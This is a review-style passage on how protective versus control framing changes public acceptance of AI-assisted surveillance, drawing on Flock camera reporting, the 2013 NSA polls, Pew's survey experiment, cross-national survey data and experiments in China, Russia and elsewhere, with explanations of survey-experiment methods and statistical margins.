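# Protective Framing and Public Acceptance of AI Monitoring

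## What a protective frame is and how its effect is measured

Protective framing means describing a monitoring system by the harm it is meant to prevent. Police departments, employers and technology companies often introduce cameras, message scanning or activity tracking this way, while critics describe the same systems by the power they give whoever runs them. Researchers in political science, psychology and communication have tried to measure how much the description changes what people will accept.

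Flock Safety's camera network has attracted both kinds of description. The American company supplies police with roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and AI software stores each car's plate number, make and other features. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported that the network had over 120,000 cameras. When Flock Safety (2024) announced a partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, it presented the cameras as a way to bring kidnapped children home. It reported more than 100 solved cases, including the abduction of a three-week-old baby in Canton, Ohio, by someone posing as a child-protection agent. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, describes the same kind of network as logging every driver who passes, suspect or not, in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which covers automated license plate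 readers. One entry concerns a Georgia police chief who tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The ACLU of Northern California's campaign page *Get the Flock Out* warns residents that the cameras are "tracking, logging, and sharing your movements without a warrant."

A resident who has read only about the baby and a neighbour who has read only about the police chief may well give a pollster different answers about the same cameras. A study of framing has to establish how much their answers differ and what exactly causes the difference.

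### Frames, acceptance and consent

Monitoring, which many laws and studies call surveillance, is the systematic collection and analysis of information about what people or organisations do. A protective frame is a description of monitoring that emphasises the harm it is meant to prevent. A control frame is a description of the same monitoring that emphasises its use to direct, judge or punish the people being monitored. Both terms refer only to how monitoring is described, so a system with a protective frame may protect nobody, and one that critics describe as control may be run scrupulously.

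*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, found that researchers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The review itself uses acceptance only to mean willingness to use the technology. That definition suits a chatbot but fits poorly with a camera on a public road, which no driver chooses to use. Monitoring needs a wider definition, in which acceptance is a favourable answer about a monitoring measure or favourable behaviour towards it, whatever the person knows about it. Someone who approves of the cameras and has never heard of police misuse still accepts them in this sense.

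Consent is narrower than acceptance: it is informed, voluntary permission for a stated use, which the person can withdraw. A driver who tells a pollster that she likes the cameras because they find missing children has accepted them, but she has not given a deputy permission to look up her car for private reasons. She can withdraw her approval only by leaving the car at home. Whether acceptance under a protective frame can ever amount to consent is a moral question that survey results can't settle.

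### Words, facts and systems

Suppose support for AI monitoring cameras rises from 30% to 40%. People may have read a different description of the same system, or learned a new fact about it, or the system itself may have changed. Studies often fail to separate these explanations, which lead to different conclusions. If the wording caused the rise, a press office can increase acceptance by rewording its description. If a new fact caused it, acceptance depends on what people learn about the system. If a change in the system caused it, people were responding to a different and possibly better set of cameras.

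In one week of August 2026, residents' views of Flock's cameras could have changed because of new information or because the system itself was changing. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*, reported that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, had fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that included searching for friends and family. A resident who turned against the cameras after reading this had learned something about the risk of misuse. Flock announced that same week that it would cut its standard storage time from 30 days to seven, require a case code for every search and lock out users whose searches looked abnormal. A resident who warmed to the cameras after that was judging a different system. Governments were also changing the system. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*,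 described them struggling to regulate plate readers they had been quick to install, with some statehouses turning to bans.

Frames rarely differ only in wording. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes equivalence frames, which state one fact in logically equivalent ways (two-thirds of voters back a policy, or one-third oppose it), from emphasis frames, which pick out different aspects of an issue. Protective and control frames are emphasis frames, as are about nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments. A protective frame therefore nearly always conveys a fact as well as an emphasis, so people who read that the cameras find missing children also learn that they do. Brugman notes that even equivalence frames convey extra information, because a speaker who mentions the two-thirds hints at which side they are on.

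Readers also fill in what a description leaves out. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of a country that is developing nuclear weapons. An experimenter tells half the respondents that the country is a democracy and the other half that it is not, to measure how democracy affects support for attacking it. But the word "democracy" also changes where respondents think the country is, so the measured effect mixes beliefs about government with beliefs about geography. In the same way, "to find missing children" may lead readers to suppose that police search the camera database seldom, or only with a judge's permission, though the text mentions neither. An experimenter can check by asking respondents who read the phrase and respondents who didn't how often they think police search the database and whether a judge must approve. If the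 two groups answer differently, the phrase has changed their beliefs about how police use the database as well as the stated purpose.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the case in the abstract did not help. Spelling out the background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but left other beliefs as unequal as before. A scenario in which chance decides whether the feature is present worked more broadly, but introduced other complications. Experimenters showed awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based studies that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed.

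A protective phrase may lead respondents to imagine a milder system. This doesn't matter to a police department that only wants to know whether the phrase wins support. But anyone who wants to conclude that people value child protection enough to put up with the cameras has to rule out this explanation for their support.

### Survey, factorial, vignette and conjoint designs

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. Suppose a computer randomly assigns each of 2,000 adults to one of two groups. The control group reads that local police plan to install cameras that read number plates. The treatment group reads the same sentence with "to help find missing children" at the end. Both groups are then asked whether they support the plan. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics, fear of crime and everything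 else that affects the answer, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference between their average answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the text and is called the treatment effect. If 30% of the control group and 36% of the treatment group support the plan, the effect is 6 percentage points. The Pew Research Center ran an experiment of this type in 2013, adding and removing phrases in a description of US government data collection.

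The control text needs as much care as the treatment text. If an experiment compares a protective frame with a control frame and has no neutral group, the experimenter may find 40% support under the protective frame and 30% under the control frame but cannot tell whether the protective frame raised support or the control frame lowered it.

Ordinary polls cannot isolate the effect of a protective frame, because people who believe that cameras protect children differ from other people in many other ways. Polls are still the usual method. In the review by Biały and colleagues, nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments.

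A factorial design varies several features at once. For example, half the respondents read that the cameras will find missing children and half that they will catch drivers with unpaid fines. Independently of that, half read that police delete the records after seven days and half after a year, which makes four versions. Every respondent counts towards both comparisons, so in a survey of 2,000 people, 1,000 still read each purpose. The design also shows whether one feature's effect depends on another, for instance whether the purpose of finding missing children raises acceptance less when police keep the records for a year.

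Experimenters often write the versions as vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined case. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study of when writers should disclose using AI, built each vignette from one of two perspectives, one of three purposes and one level of each of four procedural factors.

Conjoint analysis extends this idea. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes it as a factorial survey experiment for preferences with many dimensions. Respondents see packages, typically two at a time, whose features vary at random, and pick one. Marketing firms have long used the method to find out which product features buyers want. In an immigration study described in EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, each respondent judged five pairs of invented immigrants who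 differed on nine attributes. A study of cameras could vary their purpose, how long footage is stored, who may search it and whether a judge must approve.

The usual result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes, averaged over the other features in the proportions in which the experiment shows them. Changing those proportions can therefore change the AMCE even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose the missing-children purpose adds 12 points to a package's chances when police delete records after a week and 2 points when they keep them for a year. If the two storage times appear equally often, the AMCE is 7 points. If nine packages in ten have the one-year rule, it is 3 points (0.1 × 12 + 0.9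 × 2). Because people must choose one of two packages, an AMCE shows which camera system they prefer, but not whether they would rather have none.

### Chance and small effects

Random assignment makes groups alike on average and never exactly. The standard error of a difference measures how far the observed gap typically strays from the true one through the luck of the draw. For two groups of *n* people each, with a share *p* in support, it is roughly

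√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With support near 30% and 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the difference in support between two groups is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, or roughly plus or minus 4 points. With 250 people per group, the standard error is about 4 points and the interval is about plus or minus 8.

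Many plausible framing effects are no bigger than these margins. If an experiment with 1,000 people per group finds a gain of 3 points, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. With 250 per group, "no significant effect" is very weak evidence of no effect. Even a true gain of 6 points, a fifth of the starting support, would usually fail to reach significance. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. If the true gain is 3 points, an experiment with 250 per group can report a significant gain only when chance inflates the estimate to 8 points or more, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Detecting a true 3-point effect 80% of the time takes about 3,700 people per group.

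Comparing effects between kinds of people is harder still. If researchers use the experiment with 1,000 people per group to test whether the protective frame works better on the half of respondents who fear crime than on the half who do not, the interval around the difference between those two effects is again about plus or minus 8 points. Researchers who compare many such subgroups will find striking differences by chance. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* considers this a serious danger for conjoint studies in particular.

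### What survey answers leave out

Vignette experiments measure responses to imaginary cameras, and a larger sample does not fix this. In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, Barabas and Jerit (2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The experiments changed knowledge and attitudes, but the announcements had no discernible effect except among people who had come across the message. Unlike a press release, a vignette guarantees an attentive reader. Across 138 experiments, Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* found medium-sized framing effects on political attitudes and negligible effects on behaviour. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also caution that, in polls about AI generally, approval does not predict use.

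An experiment can also underestimate a frame's effect if respondents have already encountered the frame, which EGAP calls a pretreatment effect. By late 2026 many Americans had heard about Flock from both supporters and critics, so a sentence about missing children could tell them little. The frame could then appear to have no effect even if it had already influenced their views.

Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by telling randomly chosen participants what the experimenter expected to find. Across five designs and more than 12,000 participants, the treatment effects stayed the same. This is reassuring about anonymous online surveys, but less so about a questionnaire on workplace monitoring that an employer gives to its own staff, who have reasons to please.

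Fear of the state is a worse problem. Where criticizing the government brings punishment, a respondent may treat a question about police cameras as a test of loyalty. If both groups give the safe answer, both averages rise towards the top of the scale and a frame has little room to move them. A small effect in such a country might therefore reflect either firm opinions or guarded answers. List experiments partly avoid this problem. Respondents say only how many statements on a list apply to them, and one group's list has an extra, sensitive item. In a study of American racial attitudes that EGAP describes, the averages were 2.37 with the sensitive item and 1.95 without it, which implies that 42% of respondents held the sensitive view. The count still reveals a respondent's view if all or none of the items apply, and a frightened person may still misreport the count.

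Within these limits, an experimenter can test what affects acceptance by changing one thing about the cameras at a time. The stated purpose is the easiest to change, since it takes only a few added words. Another possible cause is disclosure of other uses, above all function creep, the later use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Perceived threat, meaning how much danger people believe they or others face, is harder to vary, because an experimenter can show respondents an alarming story but cannot randomly assign lifelong fears. The design of the system may matter through its intrusiveness (how far it reaches into private life and how finely it tracks one person) and its safeguards (the rules or bodies that limit it, such as a court order, an end date or an outside auditor). It may also matter that software, rather than a human officer, reads the plates.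 Experimenters cannot stage a real terrorist attack or epidemic, so evidence about acceptance that lasts for years after one has to come from the history of the programmes themselves.

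## What adding a security purpose does to support

Securitisation theory, which comes from the study of international relations, is the best-known account of why a security purpose should raise support for monitoring. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set it out in a 1997 book. They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with standing, usually a government, presents it as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that would otherwise be hard to justify, such as secret programmes or searches without a warrant. A government can securitise an issue even when the danger is small or not real, and it may fail to securitise a large danger.

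Two predictions about monitoring follow. A description that mentions a threat should win more support than one that doesn't, and it should work best on people who already support the government, because the public has to take the government's word for the threat. Surveys can test both predictions only in a weak form, because adding "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" to a question has less force than a president's speech on the night of an attack. Later theorists, often grouped as the Paris School, also argued that securitisation happens through routine, as officials install cameras and databases and treat more and more matters as security work, which a change in question wording can't detect.

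### The American polls of 2013

In June 2013 newspapers published documents, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, showing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares three polls taken within days of the news. In a poll by Pew and the *Washington Post*, 56% called the tracking acceptable and 41% unacceptable. CBS News found 38% in favour and 58% against, and Gallup's respondents disapproved by a margin of 16 points.

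All three pollsters told respondents that the purpose was to fight or investigate terrorism, so a protective purpose alone did not guarantee a majority. iMediaEthics attributed most of the disagreement to the questions asked just before. Pew had first asked whether investigating terrorist threats mattered more than avoiding intrusions on privacy, and CBS had first asked how worried people were about losing privacy to the fight against terrorism. That may be right, but the main questions differed too. Pew's mentioned secret court orders, and CBS's asked about the phone records of "ordinary Americans". Because the questionnaires differed in several ways at once, it is impossible to tell from these polls which difference mattered.

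Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment in a telephone survey of 2,002 US adults, conducted between 11 and 21 July. Interviewers asked whether people would favour or oppose the government collecting data on communications in the United States. Four features of the description varied at random. The government collected either records of communications, such as dates, times and phone numbers, or their content, from either phone calls or emails. The interviewer either said that the programme had court approval or did not mention courts, and either described it as part of anti-terrorism efforts or gave no purpose. In all 16 versions, the collection covered "nearly all" calls or emails, so no respondent was judging a programme aimed only at suspects.

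Support for government data collection was 9 points higher when the interviewer mentioned anti-terrorism efforts and 12 points higher when the interviewer mentioned court approval. Collecting records drew more support than collecting content. Responses were nearly the same for phone calls and emails, so Pew merged those versions, leaving eight descriptions with about 250 respondents each. Support was highest, at 41%, for the description in which the government collected only records, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was lowest, at 16%, for the one in which the government collected content and the interviewer mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. In every version, more people were opposed than in favour.

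The 9-point gain is too large to be luck. About 1,000 people heard each wording, so the margin is roughly 4 points either way and the true gain is probably between 5 and 13 points. The 12-point gain from mentioning court approval has the same margin, so the experiment does not establish that mentioning courts raises support more than mentioning terrorism does. If the effects add up, the anti-terrorism phrase accounts for 9 of the 25 points between the best and worst descriptions, court approval for 12, and the difference between records and content for the remaining 4. Pew also found that the phrase raised support by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats, but this evidence is weaker because only a few hundred people from each party heard each wording.

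The 9-point gain is harder to interpret. Many respondents had already heard in the news that the NSA's collection was aimed at terrorists, which probably shrank the gain. Others may have found it sinister that a government would collect the content of nearly all calls without giving a reason, in which case part of the gain came from removing that suspicion. Some may also have assumed that intelligence analysts would search the data only for terrorists, and that local police and tax inspectors would not use it. Pew did not ask respondents who they thought would use the data.

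### Proposed and existing programmes

In another survey the same month, Pew asked whether people approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 50% approved while 44% disapproved. Approval was 9 points higher than support for the best-received description in the experiment. The survey question did not mention courts, so it is fairer to compare it with the experimental descriptions that mentioned terrorism but not courts. If court approval added its usual 12 points, about 29% would have favoured the best-received of those, around 20 points below the survey's figure.

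Pew attributes the difference to verb tense. The experiment used descriptions that might not match the real programme, so its interviewers asked "Would you favor or oppose the government collecting data". The other survey asked about something the government was already doing. People may judge an existing programme more kindly than a proposed one. They may assume that lawyers and officials have vetted it, credit it with the absence of recent attacks, or feel that opposing it means calling for the removal of a defence.

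This is plausible, but Pew did not randomise the tense, and the two questions differed in other ways. The experimental question emphasised scale by referring to "nearly all phone calls made in the U.S.", while the other referred more vaguely to telephone and internet data. One asked whether people favoured the programme and the other whether they approved of it, and people can approve of an existing policy without having wanted it introduced. An experimenter could test the effect of tense by telling half the respondents that the government collects the data and the other half that it is considering doing so, with everything else the same. If Pew is right, a police department would gain more support by installing cameras before asking residents about them than by mentioning missing children.

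### Security wording in 29 countries

Americans in 2013 were the public of only one country, at an unusual time. In *The power of a promise* (2022), Antoine looked for the same effect in 29 countries, using 22,443 people's answers to the International Social Survey Programme, which research teams run jointly around the world. The 2016 survey asked every respondent two questions about government surveillance, each with four possible answers. The first was whether the government should be allowed to monitor emails and other online communication. The second opened with a statement that people disagree about whether governments may take certain measures "in the name of national security", then asked whether the government should be allowed to "collect information" about anyone living in the country "without their knowledge".

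Antoine treated the first question as surveillance without a justification and the second as surveillance with a security justification, and compared each person's two answers. Of the respondents, 33% were more favourable to the second, 47% gave the same answer to both and 20% were less favourable to the second. On average, acceptance was higher with the security wording.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between countries. Mentioning national security was associated with much higher acceptance of surveillance in liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway, but with lower acceptance in Hungary, India and Turkey, which scored low on an expert-based index of liberal democracy. Antoine suggests that people in liberal democracies may associate the phrase with foreign attack, while people elsewhere may associate it with a government hunting its internal opponents. This explanation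 is consistent with an experiment in China, described in the next section, in which protective wording did not increase support.

The results gave little support to the second prediction of securitisation theory. The security wording had no more effect on people who had voted for the governing party than on those who had not, and no more effect on people on the right than on the left. This resembles Pew's finding about Republicans and Democrats. However, as Antoine acknowledges, voting for the government is a crude measure of trust in it. A voter may like the prime minister but distrust the intelligence service, and the survey's phrase "your government" does not specify which of them would collect the information.

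It is unclear how much of this is an effect of the word "security", because the two questions differ in more than their justification. The first concerns emails and internet traffic, and the second concerns information of any kind about anyone, gathered in secret. Antoine argues that these differences make the estimate conservative, mainly because people hold stronger opinions on specific questions than on general ones, but the direction is hard to know. A Swede whose government has always kept a population register may find "collect information" much milder than reading emails, and would then answer the second question more favourably even without the mention of national security. Secrecy could have the opposite effect in Turkey or Hungary, where someone might object to "without their knowledge" and have no particular reaction to "national security". Antoine found that a communist past did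 not explain the pattern, which rules out one version of this objection but not the others.

The survey did not randomly assign respondents to a wording, and it always asked the questions in the same order. The fixed order kept the security phrase from influencing answers to the first question, but the first question could still influence answers to the second, for instance by making people want to seem consistent. The contrast between liberal and less liberal countries is also based on 29 countries that differ in wealth, internet use and much else. The analysis controls for past terrorism, but the contrast could still be due to an omitted factor that correlates with experts' ratings of democracy.

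The less people accepted surveillance in the first question, the more their answer rose in the second. Antoine reads this as evidence against the idea that frames polarise people by strengthening the views they already hold. Much of the rise may instead be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by milder ones. A woman who is mildly against surveillance might, on a bad day, tick "definitely should not" for the first question. Asked nearly the same thing a few minutes later, she is likely to tick something milder, whatever the wording. The upper limit of the scale may also contribute, because someone who first ticks "definitely should" can only repeat that answer or choose a lower one.

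The size of this artefact is easy to work out in a simple case. If the answers to two questions have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, then the slope that relates the change between them to the first answer is

*r* − 1

With a correlation of 0.6, the slope is −0.4, so someone who starts one point lower on the scale will, on average, rise 0.4 points more even if the security phrase has no effect. To find out whether sceptics respond more to the phrase, a researcher would have to measure scepticism with separate questions and then randomly choose who hears the phrase.

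The same noise affects the headline figures. If the two questions were equivalent and people answered a little carelessly, about as many would move up as down. The 33% who rose and the 20% who fell therefore include an unknown number whose answers changed for reasons other than the wording. The 13-point difference is better evidence of a wording effect, but it reflects all the differences between the two questions.

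Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, offer a partial check on the finding about regimes. They ran randomised experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States, in which people judged a digital platform that would make dealings with officials easier and help hold lawbreakers to account. Approval of the basic version was 75% in Estonia, 70% in Russia, 67% in Turkey, 66% in Germany and 46% in the United States, which does not match how democratic the countries are. The treatments gave examples of the offences that the platform would punish, so they do not test the phrase "national security". The results make it less likely that people in less democratic countries are generally warier of government data collection. If Antoine's reversal is real, it has to come from something narrower, such as the phrase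 itself or the secrecy in the second question.

### Facial recognition and AI

The monitoring in these surveys either did not involve AI or was not described as involving it. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, ran a randomised experiment on AI software that identifies people in public places from camera footage. In the summer of 2023 they gave each of 983 Germans one of four short descriptions, in which the police used the software either to identify criminals or to secure public events, and either on live video or on recordings. The respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with banning the technology, requiring the police to commission independent tests of it, and registering every system in a public database.

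Neither the purpose nor the timing made a significant difference to any of the three outcomes. Support for a ban was 0.035 points lower when the purpose was to identify criminals, with an interval from 0.22 points lower to 0.15 points higher. This can be compared with Pew's result in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. With about 30% of people in favour, Pew's 9 percentage points come to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, while the German interval runs from about 0.14 lower to 0.09 higher. So if the choice between these two purposes affects support for a ban, the effect is smaller than the one Pew found by adding a purpose.

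The two results don't conflict, because both German descriptions said the police would use the software to keep the public safe. The experiment compared one kind of safety purpose with another, so it doesn't estimate what a protective purpose adds to a bare description. The respondents also came from a volunteer panel that does not represent the German population. Still, the result is awkward for lawmakers who rely on such distinctions. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. It allows identification from recordings, under stricter conditions than ordinary software. The respondents wanted about the same rules for all four descriptions. Kieslich and Lünich could not tell whether people failed to see the differences in risk or saw them and found all four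 uses equally risky.

Very different purposes do produce large gaps in support. Kugler (2024), in *What Does the Public Think About Government Use of Facial Recognition?*, asked representative samples of Americans how comfortable they were with possible government uses. Of those asked, 81.5% were more comfortable than not with searching a city for a missing child, and 41.2% with using traffic cameras to enforce jaywalking laws. That 40-point gap is far bigger than any in Pew's experiment, but it doesn't show how a protective description changes support for a given system, because fining pedestrians is a different use of the technology and affects different people. In the same survey, 68.5% were comfortable with searching the city for a car thief, 13 points fewer than for the child. This comparison is narrower, but the searches still differ in whom the police are looking for and what happens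 when they find them.

In England and Wales the gap was smaller still. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 3,920 people, who read about a police van scanning the faces of passers-by. In the survey, 91% found the scanning at least sometimes acceptable for finding vulnerable people, and 88% for finding suspects. This is a low bar, since someone who would allow the van only at an airport after a bomb threat counts as accepting it. Because acceptance was already so high for finding suspects, a protective purpose could hardly raise it. When asked the more demanding question of whether they supported police use of facial recognition overall, 64% said they did. While 71% named finding vulnerable or missing people as a benefit of the technology, only 23% said that it made them feel personally safer.

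An experiment on another kind of security measure suggests how a security frame might affect support. Tran, Diep and Booth (2025), in *National security versus freedom of speech*, surveyed 498 Americans who did not use TikTok about a national ban on the Chinese-owned video app, framed as a matter of either national security or free speech. Seeing TikTok as a national security threat was associated with greater support for the ban only among people who read the security version. The frame seems to have reminded people of a worry they already had and connected it to the policy. If the same is true of monitoring, a protective frame would do little to raise support among residents who don't worry about the harm in question. But the sample is small for this kind of comparison, and banning an app differs from monitoring people.

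Albert's *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones* describes an experiment, planned for January 2025, that comes closer to the question. It would vary, among other things, whether the German government monitors phones to fight terrorism or crime, whether it needs a court order and whether it uses AI. Like Kieslich and Lünich, Albert compares two protective purposes. With 1,000 participants, about 500 would read each purpose. If the answers were yes or no, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. The effect Pew found from adding a purpose where there was none was only slightly larger than that, and the difference between fighting terrorism and fighting crime is likely to be smaller.

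Most respondents to a 2025 American poll rejected the anti-terrorism justification when they were also offered an argument against it. In YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025), which polled 1,131 citizens, 24% called the collection and analysis of Americans' phone and internet data justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime, and 56% called it an unnecessary intrusion. The 24% is not evidence of a fall from Pew's 50%, because Pew did not offer "unnecessary intrusion" as an answer. Later in the YouGov questionnaire, 42% said they would give up more personal privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism", and 33% said they would not. In this later question the benefit was assumed, while in the first it was only a reason given for the monitoring. The 18-point gap between 24% and 42% has other possible causes, including the loaded word "intrusion", but it is what one would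 expect if many Americans care about the protection and doubt that the monitoring provides it.

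## What disclosing a control purpose does to support

Participants in the experiments so far have mostly read a reassuring reason for monitoring or no reason at all. But governments can also use cameras and databases to punish critics or record everybody's habits, and several research teams have tested how learning this affects support. Much of this work comes from China, where state media usually present monitoring as protection, so researchers can still tell many people about uses they didn't know of.

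### Students and the social credit system

China's social credit system is a collection of programmes, many run by cities, that reward or punish people based on how trustworthy officials judge them to be. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from a Stanford University centre, 43 cities had pilot schemes by 2018. People on a blacklist could lose access to trains, hotels, loans or government jobs. Most schemes shared data between offices and did not watch anyone in real time, but at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters.

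In 2019 Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao ran a survey experiment, published in 2022, with 750 students at three Chinese universities. They randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. One group read how the system helps keep social order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Another read how it can serve political repression, for instance by punishing someone who criticised the government. A third group read both accounts, and a control group read neither.

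Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while reading about social order did not raise it. The second result is less certain because each group had fewer than 200 students. If the standard deviation of their answers was about 2 points, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups was roughly 0.4 points either way. That is less than half the 0.9-point drop, but it means the study could have missed a modest rise.

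The real fall in support may also be larger than the measured one. Students who had just read that the system punishes people for criticising the government had a new reason not to criticise it in a questionnaire, so some may have given the system a high score even though they thought worse of it.

The 7.5 is hard to interpret. Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What do young Chinese think about social credit*, surveyed students at three Chinese universities at about the same time and warned against easy conclusions about broad approval. They describe social credit as a package of many policies. A student who gives it a high score may be thinking of a blacklist for people who don't pay their debts, and an example about a punished critic could bring a different policy to mind. If so, part of the fall in the score came from students judging a different policy.

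Few of the students could have learned about repression from the official news. Xu, Kostka and Cao classified 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state media outlets and judged 2.8% of them, about 18, to be negative. According to SCCEI, only one sentence in one of those negative reports mentioned possible political repression.

### Cameras and phones

*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found that disclosure also lowers support when people are given the protective case for surveillance. Chen and Zhan ran the same online experiment twice in the spring of 2023, with 1,049 people from one Chinese survey company's pool and 1,084 from another's. Most people in these pools were under 40. Everyone read that cameras make it hard for criminals to escape and that health codes, which rated people's infection risk during the Covid-19 pandemic,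 had helped to trace infected people.

The control group read nothing more. The mass-monitoring group also read that the state uses cameras and phones to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. The repression group read instead that the state had used these tools to suppress dissent, with examples that included health codes used to stop bank customers from withdrawing their money. The last group read both additions. Everyone then rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table gives the average rating for each kind and how much each addition changed it relative to the control group, with the two samples combined.

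| Tool | Average support | Mass monitoring | Repression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public areas | about 3.35 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Phone location tracking | about 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Analysis of phone use | about 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

Only the smallest change, the 0.05-point fall in support for public cameras, could easily be chance. Support fell more for phone monitoring than for cameras. It fell furthest for location tracking when people read both additions, and Chen and Zhan suspect that the combination reminded them of officials using phone tracking to restrict their travel during the pandemic.

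The effects of disclosure are small compared with the differences between the tools. Average support was about 1.15 points lower for analysing what people do on their phones than for cameras in public areas, which is four times the largest effect of disclosure and about ten times its effect on public cameras. This gap may be somewhat inflated, because each person rated all four tools and may have rated the phone tools lower by contrast with the cameras. Even so, a government that wanted more support would gain far more by choosing a milder tool than by hiding what it does with the data.

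Chen and Zhan's averages show a gentler shift than the "resistance threshold" they describe, beyond which people turn against monitoring. Support for public cameras stayed well above 3, the score for "support", after people read about both mass monitoring and repression. Support for location tracking fell from about 2.9 to about 2.6, still just above the midpoint of 2.5. Support for analysis of phone use averaged 2.2 across all the groups, so most of the resistance was to the tool itself.

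The mass-monitoring text had less effect than the repression text for every tool. Chen and Zhan suggest that Chinese citizens are used to mass monitoring but less familiar with monitoring used against particular people. Another possible reason is that the rating questions described every tool as a way to monitor citizens' activities, travel or behaviour, so the control group also learned about monitoring when it rated the tools.

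The repression text changed the tone as well as the facts. It drew on cases that Chinese state media had reported, but it also described the state as having "exploited" the technology. A version with the same cases and neutral verbs would have shown how much of the fall in support came from the facts.

*Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,600 people in China. It compared Western and Chinese media framing of the system, and varied whether people read that the system monitors financial or social behaviour. Western framing went with lower support only when people believed that the system monitored social behaviour. A hostile tone alone should have lowered support in both cases. It seems more likely that people found the Western account alarming only when the facts made it plausible, and a record of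 unpaid loans is difficult to portray as repression.

The result is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect in one condition and a nonsignificant one in the other do not establish that the two effects differ. If the four combinations were equally common, about 400 people read each, and the margin of error on the difference between the two framing effects was nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The anti-terrorism phrase in Pew's experiment had an effect of about that size.

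### The same disclosure outside China

Disclosure has a similar effect in several other countries. In their five-country study, Karpa and Rochlitz told all respondents that the digital platform would help to prosecute people who "violate law and order". They then gave some respondents an example of a person banned from public transport for breaking a playground bench, others an example of a person banned for joining an unauthorised protest, and others both examples. The control group got no example.

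In Russia, interviewers telephoned 2,462 people in October 2022. Approval of the platform was 70.1% in the control group, 67.3% in the group that heard the bench example and 45.9% in the group that heard the protest example. The 24-point fall is more than twice the gain Pew found from mentioning terrorism. Karpa and Rochlitz point out that all anti-government protests in Russia were unauthorised by then. Russians who approved of prosecuting people who "violate law and order" had apparently not been picturing protesters. The vague phrase worked as a protective frame because listeners took it to mean offenders they disliked.

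When Russians heard both examples, 59.6% approved. Adding the vandalism example thus recovered almost 14 of the 24 points lost with the protest example, although it had not raised approval on its own. With around 600 people in each group, the margin of error on those 14 points is between 5 and 6, so the recovery is well outside it. Karpa and Rochlitz think the vandalism example may have eased people's worry that the platform was mainly a tool against dissent. If so, experiments that test protective wording alone may understate its value to a government, because its main use may be to reduce the loss of support when a control purpose is disclosed.

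The protest example also significantly lowered approval in online surveys of about 1,000 people each in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. The Chinese results are therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to China, such as censorship. People in the three countries apparently understood the example of a punished protester in much the same way. The pattern was different for the phrase "national security", which was associated with lower acceptance in some less liberal countries.

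In the United States the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Americans aged 60 and over were more favourable when the platform could punish protesters, while Americans with liberal views were less favourable. Some of the older respondents presumably saw punishing unauthorised protest as part of the protection. Disclosure lowers support only if people dislike the use it discloses, and researchers who label a text "repression" assume in advance that respondents should see it that way.

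### Why disclosure moves people more than reassurance

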